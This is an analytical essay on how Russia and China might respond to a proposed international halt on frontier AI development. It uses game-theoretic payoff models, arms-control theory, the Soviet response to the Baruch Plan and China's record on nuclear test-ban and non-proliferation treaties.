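# How Russia and China might respond to a proposed halt on frontier AI

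## What a halt would ask of a state and how a state weighs it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Since 2025, scientists, legislators and some of the companies' own staff have asked governments to slow, cap or stop it. They fear that developers will lose control of their systems, or that criminals and hostile states will use them. A more specific worry in many recent appeals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and progress outruns anyone's ability to check it.

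A halt is an agreed stop to building AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed one in negotiations, and the US administration opposes the idea. So nobody knows how Russia or China would respond. Their responses can only be inferred from what each state now stands to gain or lose in AI, and from how Moscow and Beijing have responded to eighty years of requests to limit powerful technologies, from the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy to the current United Nations talks on military AI.

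### Four requests that share a name

People who call for a "pause" or "slowdown" may want any of four things, some of which would require a state to give up much more than others.

The least demanding option is a voluntary slowdown by companies, in which developers take longer over each model and no government signs anything. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has put off the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A country whose companies slow down may lose a little of its lead, but the companies can speed up again whenever they choose.

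A pause by one state goes further, because a government orders its own developers to stop regardless of what foreigners do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would suspend advanced AI development in the United States until federal rules exist and would permanently outlaw superintelligent systems, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

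Under a mutual cap on training compute, two or more states agree not to train any model using more than a set number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a crude proxy for capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. A cap on compute is attractive because a very large training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can measure more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

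A ban on superintelligence would prohibit AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, without limiting the pace of other AI development. Developers could go on improving ordinary products, but somebody would have to decide which projects lead to superintelligence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They make that objection to case-by-case regulation of models, but it also applies to a ban.

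The word "superintelligence" is now ambiguous. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". American officials who speak of superintelligence after that date usually mean AI in general, so a promise to cooperate on "super intelligence" is not a promise about machines that surpass humans.

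A government that joined a mutual cap would have to know where its large computing clusters are and what runs on them. It would have to punish developers who exceeded the limit, including its own military laboratories, and let rivals check that it had done so. It would also give up whatever benefits the next models might have brought. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this last loss as a general difficulty for arms control, because states want to end expensive competition over a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. Frontier models, unlike nuclear warheads, have many civilian customers.

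### Who asks for what, and Washington's answer

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies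 agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the employees want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause now. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting. In his blunter follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants Congress to adopt measures including mandatory testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. InfoCom reports that he also wants the United States to block shipments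 of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese remote access to data centres.

That combination matters for everything that follows. His plan is a slowdown with the American lead held in place by export controls, and he says so openly. A Chinese official reading it would have reason to see a request to stay behind. (This is an inference about how the offer looks from the other side, not a report of what anyone in Beijing said.)

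Critics in the United States think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, said that nothing in the November essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models at once and Washington to negotiate a deal with China that makes the stop international, Common Dreams reported in November. Fithian's version comes closest to a halt, and it would have the United States pause before negotiating with China.

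The US administration rejects all of it. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces the refusal to the view that AI is the central contest with China and that light regulation helps America win it. On 26 September, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that the country was not going to put on brakes, likened fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and ruled out joint work with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

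The US position has not softened since then. On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which Xi hosted, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust" rather than "globalist", which would make the refusal even broader.) On 3 December, his officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, and they set dates for hiring auditors, convening board committees and putting internal controls in place. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concerns the pace of development.

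### Racing and halting as a choice

Game theorists have three standard explanations for why a government would keep building a technology it fears. Each describes a different relation between two rivals who can either race or halt.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a mutual halt to the mutual race that results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies, and people often apply it to the states behind them. In the more hopeful assurance game, or stag hunt, each side wants to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races, so the obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. The name "stag hunt" comes from hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare. In chicken, a mutual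 race is the worst outcome for both. Each side wants to race if the other halts, but would halt if it were sure the other would race.

Which of these describes frontier AI depends on how likely a catastrophe seems and on who is ahead. The following example shows how, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. Its chance is p if both race, half of p if only one races, and zero if both halt. A state that races alone gains 40, and a state that halts alone loses 40. If both race, the leader gains 10 and the laggard loses 10. If both halt, each gets 0. Multiplying the cost of catastrophe by its chance gives these expected payoffs, with p written as a fraction:

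| | Laggard races | Laggard halts |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | Leader: 10 − 1,000p. Laggard: −10 − 1,000p | Leader: 40 − 500p. Laggard: −40 − 500p |
| Leader halts | Leader: −40 − 500p. Laggard: 40 − 500p | Leader: 0. Laggard: 0 |

If the leader races, the laggard gets −10 − 1,000p from racing and −40 − 500p from halting, so racing is better when 500p is less than 30, or p is below 6%. If the leader halts, the laggard gets 40 − 500p from racing and 0 from halting, so racing is better when p is below 8%. So when p is below 6%, racing is the laggard's best choice whatever the leader does.

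If the laggard races, the leader gets 10 − 1,000p from racing and −40 − 500p from halting, so racing is better when p is below 10%. If the laggard halts, the leader again gets 40 − 500p from racing and 0 from halting, so racing is better when p is below 8%. Racing is therefore the leader's best choice whatever the laggard does when p is below 8%. The leader keeps racing at higher values of p than the laggard because it gains something from a mutual race.

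If both states halt, each gets 0. If both race, the laggard gets −10 − 1,000p, so it prefers a mutual halt at any p, even zero. The leader gets 10 − 1,000p from the race, so it prefers a mutual halt only when p is above 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Leader | Laggard | Outcome without a binding deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Races regardless, and likes the race better than a mutual halt | Races regardless, but would prefer a mutual halt | Both race |
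| 1% to 6% | Races regardless, but would prefer a mutual halt | Races regardless, but would prefer a mutual halt | Both race (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 6% to 8% | Races regardless | Does the opposite of the leader, as in chicken | Leader races, laggard halts |
| 8% to 10% | Does the same as the laggard, as in an assurance game | Halts regardless | Both halt |
| Above 10% | Halts regardless | Halts regardless | Both halt |

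Each government acts on its own estimate of p, and the two estimates may differ. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax falls in the top row, where even a perfectly kept mutual halt would leave their country worse off than the race, so no bargain is possible. Trump's September remarks fit that row well, since he both denied the danger and cited the lead. A leader who put p at 3% would still race but would want a deal.

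The example also makes the questionable assumption that the risk halves if one state stops. If the risk instead stays at p as long as either state races, a state with a racing rival gains no safety by halting and only loses its position, so it races at every value of p. If the rival halts, racing has a payoff of 40 − 1,000p, which exceeds the payoff of 0 from halting only when p is below 4%. Above 4%, the two states are in a true assurance game. Both would halt if each trusted the other to, and both would race if neither did, even at a 50% chance of disaster. Much of the disagreement over whether America should pause first depends on this assumption. Those who favour going first have to believe that a unilateral stop lowers the danger or changes what the rival does.

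### Relative gains, and the laggard who expects to win

The tens and forties in the table are relative gains, so one state wins what the other loses. The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out for a government that cares only about its position compared with its rival's. The leader's margin over the laggard is 20 if both race, 80 if the leader races alone, minus 80 if it halts alone and 0 if both halt, whatever the value of p. Such a government therefore races at any level of danger. Few governments can care so little about survival, but the arithmetic shows why an appeal to shared risk is less persuasive the more a government focuses on its rivalry.

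The laggard's preference for a mutual halt is also less solid than it looks in the table, because it assumes the laggard expects to stay behind. Let q be the laggard's own estimate of the chance that it overtakes and ends the race as the leader. A mutual race then brings it 10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, an average of 20q − 10 before counting the catastrophe. When q is below one half, this average is negative and the laggard still prefers the halt at any p. When q is above one half, the average is positive and the laggard prefers the race if p is low enough. A laggard that gives itself a 75% chance of overtaking prefers the race whenever p is below 0.5%, and one that is certain of overtaking has the same threshold as the leader, 1%.

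Those percentages are small because the prize in the example is small. If winning the race were worth 40 and losing it −40, a laggard sure of overtaking would refuse a mutual halt at any p below 4%. With AI the prize could be very large. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. It adds that an AI race might yield a lasting monopoly, and so may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

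A halt can also hurt a laggard that has no hope of overtaking the leader. The example gives both sides 0 for a mutual halt, which ignores the leader's existing advantage. A real halt would leave the leader with better models, more chips and more trained engineers. If the laggard's loss from being frozen in second place is 20, it prefers the race until p passes 1%. Adding export controls to the halt increases that loss, while letting the laggard catch up to a common ceiling reduces it by giving up some of the leader's advantage.

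### Why wanting the same deal is not enough

When p is between 1% and 6%, both states in the example would rather halt together than race together, but they race anyway. At p = 5%, a state that breaks a mutual halt while its rival keeps it gets 15 instead of 0. Each government can see that the other will have this reason to break the halt, and no higher authority can enforce it, so neither can believe the other's promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon made it central to explaining why states fight wars that both would gain by settling.

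The risk of discovery makes cheating less attractive. Suppose discovery sends both sides straight back to the mutual race. At p = 5%, the laggard risks a loss of 60 to gain 15, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes 20%. The leader risks a loss of only 40, so the chance must exceed about 27%. At p = 2%, cheating while the other side complies is worth 30 and the mutual race is less bad, so the required chances rise to 50% for the laggard and 75% for the leader. The less a government fears the technology, the better the monitoring must be to deter it from cheating. These figures also assume that cheating is discovered before it yields an advantage. A state capable of breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, keeps some of that advantage even if caught.

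In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms races are so common, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side in. The problem, they argue, is that this access reveals too much. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to assure the monitoring side and secure enough for the side under inspection, but the steps that increase transparency can destroy security. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

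Their model has two states. B may invest in arms, and A may either offer B a settlement or take some costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or counter-arming. Investing costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If B invests, A notices with probability τ, and τ is higher if B has opened itself to monitoring. Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A may respond with an arms race or a war. Under a deal B refrains and A rewards it with better terms. A deal that relies only on what A can see from outside is possible when

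δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Here S is the value the deal saves compared with having no deal, W is what B could win in a conflict once newly armed, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

If τ is high enough the left side approaches δS, and since Coe and Vaynman take λ to be small, the temptation stays modest. Good monitoring from outside would thus rescue most deals. Where A cannot see well enough from outside, B must open up. That raises τ, but it also improves A's prospects in a conflict and worsens B's. The model therefore yields no agreement when three conditions hold together:

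- B finds arming attractive enough to do it in the absence of a deal.
- A's own intelligence is too weak, given the temptation, to deter secret cheating.
- Every degree of openness that would deter B also hands A so large an advantage that A would do better to break the deal and exploit it.

In an appendix Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results stand.

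They test the idea on Iraq after the Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War. By their count, these arms races make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government expected Washington to use them to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. Britain between the wars resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered the building of capital ships, which spies could count without inspecting shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

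Older scholarship blamed domestic politics instead, arguing that hawks at home block agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks win because the trade-off is severe, since each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's sceptics. That may be right for superpowers counting missiles, but it seems less certain for AI, where companies and ministries with large stakes in the technology might oppose a halt however well inspectors could verify it.

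Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that A never mistakes innocent activity for arming, but a data centre full of chips may be training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. They also assume that any single period of cheating brings little gain, so A has time to react. As λ approaches 1, τ drops out of the inequality. If one secret training run could produce a decisive system, monitoring would no longer sustain the deal, because the cheating would be discovered only after it had succeeded. Whether recursive self-improvement makes such a run possible is disputed, and a government's view on this should strongly affect whether it thinks any halt is enforceable.

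Better tools for monitoring an agreement may also help a state to spy, which makes the other state less willing to be open. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI surveillance. For an AI treaty, the question is whether an inspector could confirm the size of a training run without learning how to copy the model.

### Questions for each case

The historical cases differ from AI, most of all in how well governments understood the danger, but asking the same questions about each makes them comparable.

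1. Who was ahead when the limit came up, and who expected to be ahead later? The example gives leader and laggard different reasons to refuse, and a laggard that foresees overtaking behaves like a leader.
2. What would the limit have frozen? A ban on a weapon that nobody yet relies on costs both sides about the same. A ban on further tests or further building, after one side has finished its own, does not.
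3. What could the parties check, and would they have had to let anyone in? Satellites and other tools that a state operates from outside, known as national technical means, put much less strain on security than inspectors do.
4. What did the state actually do? It may have signed, refused, stalled while it built, signed once it had caught up, or signed and cheated.

The last question matters most, because speeches are poor evidence of whether a state would keep a halt. In the example, the laggard prefers a mutual halt at every value of p, so it can praise one sincerely. But at any p below 8%, it would also gain by breaking that halt if the leader kept it and nobody was watching.

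## The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan, 1946 to 1949

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed that an international body take control of the technology. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb as fast as it could. This is the clearest case on record of a country that led in a technology asking one that was behind to stop developing it. Soviet documents now show part of what Stalin and his diplomats told each other about the proposal.

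### What Washington offered

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. In March their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police atomic plants under national control. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. States would keep their power stations and ordinary research, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over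 information first, then facilities, and its bombs last. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe note that the consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants. He said the advantage was that anyone else seen running such a plant would give "an unambiguous danger signal".

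Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could block: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." His reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch also proposed that the Authority survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw, having given up little.

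### Gromyko's counter-proposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement. At the end of July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

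Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. It was demobilising its army while Soviet troops were in central Europe, and it would have given up its main deterrent with no way of knowing whether the Soviet programme had stopped. The United States was no more likely to accept these terms than the Soviet Union was to accept Baruch's sequence.

The Soviet position shifted slightly in autumn 1946. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. In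 December a General Assembly committee unanimously passed a resolution on arms reduction that included much of Molotov's wording.

It would be easy to make too much of this. Skobel'tsyn's complaint was that the Soviet position looked weak, and the inspection bodies would have sat in a system where Moscow could block action. The concession improved the Soviet case in public without settling when inspectors would arrive or what they could see. (That is an inference from the cables, which do not record Stalin explaining himself.)

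At the end of December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions did not stop the report from going to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they aimed at a monopoly. He complained that eight months had been wasted because Washington would not ban atomic weapons until its full system of control was in place.

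Moscow kept making offers. A Soviet collection of disarmament documents hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive lists a June 1947 draft with detailed controls and a 1948 proposal to start prohibition and control at the same time. The 1948 proposal would have gone at least halfway toward meeting the American objection about the order of these steps. The collection's editors say the United States rejected both, but they blame Washington for everything, so the collection is a record of what Moscow wanted credit for. In November 1948, Moscow still told its delegation that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons, according to a directive summarised in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

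The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. One war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Five months after the test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

### Why Moscow refused

Gromyko did invoke sovereignty, but the archives and the historians who have worked in them point to more specific reasons for Soviet opposition, some of which a different offer might have addressed. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, instead draws the general lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit.

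In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash effort to build an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more in absolute terms than the American project. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. In the terms of the payoff example, he was a laggard who thought the danger was low and his chance of overtaking, or at least drawing level, was high, and a government with those beliefs has little reason to want a mutual halt.

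Stalin had good reason to fear inspection. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. One obstacle was that their planners did not know where to aim, since Soviet atomic sites were scattered and American intelligence was poor. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have identified many of the targets. This is an unusually clear case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The Americans also had something to hide. They had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet government would have had less to fear from them if it had known this.

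Moscow also distrusted whoever would be in charge of international control. The United States and its allies had most of the votes in the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected that any controlling body would be "in reality, probably… American". That helps to explain why Soviet diplomats insisted on keeping the veto. The argument over it lasted months, but Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wasting his effort by opposing it, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even with war, whatever the voting rules were.

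*Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, also objected to the order of steps, asking why America should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, an American cabinet member, made the same objection to Truman in private. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

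### Whether any version could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their view, better drafting would not have helped, because Stalin would have seen any monitoring that satisfied the American military as a threat to his survival. They can imagine success only if circumstances had been rather different. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, for example, and the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that his successors would have been more accommodating. Or the two countries might have been roughly equal in both conventional and atomic arms, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

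Gromyko came to the same conclusion about Stalin. Forty years later he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko took part in the talks, but Soviet diplomats had little say in atomic policy, and he was speaking with four decades of hindsight. Stalin's continued work on a bomb during the talks does not prove much either. The Americans kept building bombs too, and a government that might have accepted a good offer would still have wanted a bomb in case none came.

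In 1944, two years before the Baruch Plan, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the atomic bomb project and open talks on control before anyone had a bomb. A limit at that point would have frozen two unfinished programmes, though the American one was far ahead. Neither leader took up the idea, and Roosevelt came to see Bohr as a possible security risk. Stalin might well have refused a limit, but nobody proposed one to him while both sides could have given up something similar.

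Historians also disagree about whether Washington made the offer sincerely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study issued in the 1970s as Washington prepared for new arms talks with Moscow, treats the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argues that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. American officials probably differed in their sincerity. Oppenheimer's group seems to have believed in its scheme. Baruch would accept a deal only if America made no substantial compromise, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for show. The Soviet collection quotes the line "Don't let us be the first to disarm!" from Baruch's memoirs as proof of bad faith.

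The difference between these Americans was hard to see from Moscow. Stalin had to judge an offer that its drafters partly meant and that Baruch, who presented it, meant less. Whether or not they were sincere, the terms let Washington back out with little to lose.

### How far the case fits AI

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the episode because influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up, despite deep uncertainty and a rival close behind. They warn that it is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side. They also list many ways AI differs from nuclear weapons.

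The closest match is the position of the laggard. If a halt began with a register of large computing clusters, China would have to disclose its chips and sites while American companies kept the better models, and Chinese officials could object to it much as Wallace objected to Baruch. The supply of materials matches too. While Washington was proposing international control, it was secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium. Amodei's plan likewise pairs restraint with control of a scarce input, in his case chips, though he does it openly. (No Chinese or Russian statement is the source of these comparisons.)

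On verification, the 1940s resemble the AI case more closely than Zaidi and Dafoe allow. They note that states can monitor nuclear work from outside more easily than AI work, which is true of missile deployments and test explosions. But in the 1940s many American officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. A government trying to judge a rival's AI work from outside may be closer to the position of those officials than to that of the later Cold War negotiators who counted missiles by satellite.

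Unlike the atomic bomb in 1946, today's American AI models belong to private companies. Truman's government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, so Stalin only had to question its intentions. A foreign government today would also have to ask whether Washington could make those companies comply. Zaidi and Dafoe expected companies to push AI forward whatever governments did. That prediction seemed more reliable in 2021 than it does now that Anthropic has delayed a training run and asked for rules.

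The gap between the sides is also smaller now. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so a freeze would have left the Soviet Union without one. Chinese companies already build and sell advanced AI models, which they would keep under a freeze. The two sides are therefore closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have made a bargain possible. But there are also more developers to monitor, and the leading country has less to offer in exchange.

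The largest difference may be that Stalin's bombs were a danger mainly to other people, while an AI system that escapes its developers' control could first hurt the country that built it. This would give a government a reason to restrain its own programme that Stalin never had, but only if it believed in the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that everyone could see what an atomic bomb did, whereas the accident risks of AI can seem theoretical or far-fetched.

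Clear evidence that a technology is dangerous can lead a government to pursue it faster. Hiroshima showed how destructive the atomic bomb was, and Moscow responded by speeding up its own programme. An alarming demonstration of a frontier model's capabilities might have the same effect today on a country that is behind in AI, especially if it looked more like a working weapon than an accident.

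## China and the nuclear treaties, 1963 to 2026

On 25 July 1963, fourteen years after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union finished negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty with the United States and Britain. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. China refused to join, and fifteen months later it became the next country to test a bomb. It has since gone from denouncing nuclear treaties to joining some of them, but it still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal.

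### The test ban of 1963

Beijing answered within a week, proposing on 31 July that heads of government meet to agree on the total prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Under the terms printed in Peking Review (1963), no country would use, export, import, manufacture or test them. Like the Soviet Union when Gromyko proposed his convention in 1946, China had no nuclear weapons at the time, but it would have had to end a costly programme to develop them.

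Beijing called the treaty that the three powers had actually agreed "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The Chinese Government (1964) repeated that phrase when it announced its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964, and said the treaty was meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly.

The complaint had some merit. The three signatories had done their early tests in the open air and could continue underground. A newcomer that signed would have had to test its first device underground, where explosions are harder to stage and measure. China did not manage an underground test until 1969. Beijing was also right to suspect that the treaty was aimed at it. Declassified American records show that President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it.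 Khrushchev was not interested, but in 1959 he had already stopped helping China build a bomb.

Moscow also misjudged how far behind China was, an example of how a lagging country can judge its own chances better than its rival does. In August 1963 the Soviet government said that China was not ready to make nuclear arms "in any quantity" and that two or three bombs would exhaust its economy, as NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than four years later.

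### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons, provided they promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. China had carried out five tests by the cut-off date, so it could have joined as a nuclear-weapon state without giving up any warheads. It refused, calling the treaty another American and Soviet attempt at monopoly, and stayed out for 24 years.

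Beijing refused to join the treaty because it objected to the principle that two superpowers could decide who was allowed a bomb. It did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations, which the government in Taiwan kept until 1971. Later it also had nuclear exports to protect. Military need cannot explain the refusal, because the treaty did not limit China's arsenal.

By the time China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, staying out had become more awkward. Many governments had shunned Beijing after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. France, the only other nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one outside.

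Even after China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese company sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets in the mid-1990s, which are used in machines that enrich uranium. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit.

China now defends the treaty as a member. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for vigilance against a non-nuclear state, plainly Japan, that was accumulating plutonium and openly discussing a bomb, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Beijing once condemned the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but that division now protects its advantage over its neighbours.

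### What the last tests were worth

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It would have required China to give up much more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because of how designers develop warheads.

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it undergoes a chain reaction. Radiation from that explosion then compresses and ignites the secondary, which usually supplies most of the yield. To make the warhead lighter, designers use less explosive and less plutonium in the primary. If they trim too much, the primary releases too little energy to ignite the secondary, and the weapon produces a small fraction of its intended yield. Computer models help designers estimate how much they can trim, but the models contain approximations that must be adjusted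 to match measurements from real explosions.

By the usual count, the United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests when it stopped testing, and China had carried out 45. The United States also had faster computers and was paying for new laboratories to study warheads without exploding them. A test ban therefore left American designers with more data and better tools for using it. South Asian Voices' *Assessing the Impact of China's MIRVs on South Asia*, discussing work by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, also says that signing put China at a technical disadvantage, because American laboratories could simulate new designs in a way that China might not be able to match.

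Formal negotiations began in January 1994, after Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing. China exploded six more devices during the talks in Geneva. It has not said exactly what they were for, but Western analysts generally connect them with a smaller warhead for the road-mobile DF-31 missile and a submarine-launched counterpart. China's older long-range missiles carried very heavy warheads and sat in fixed silos that an enemy might destroy in a first strike. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so a missile that could survive an attack mattered more to it than almost anything else the tests could provide.

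China announced its last nuclear test and a moratorium on testing in a statement dated 29 July 1996, which the IAEA circulated in its *Communication of 1 August 1996* (1996). Beijing said that more than thirty years of effort had given it a streamlined and effective nuclear self-defence force, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, immediately after the United States.

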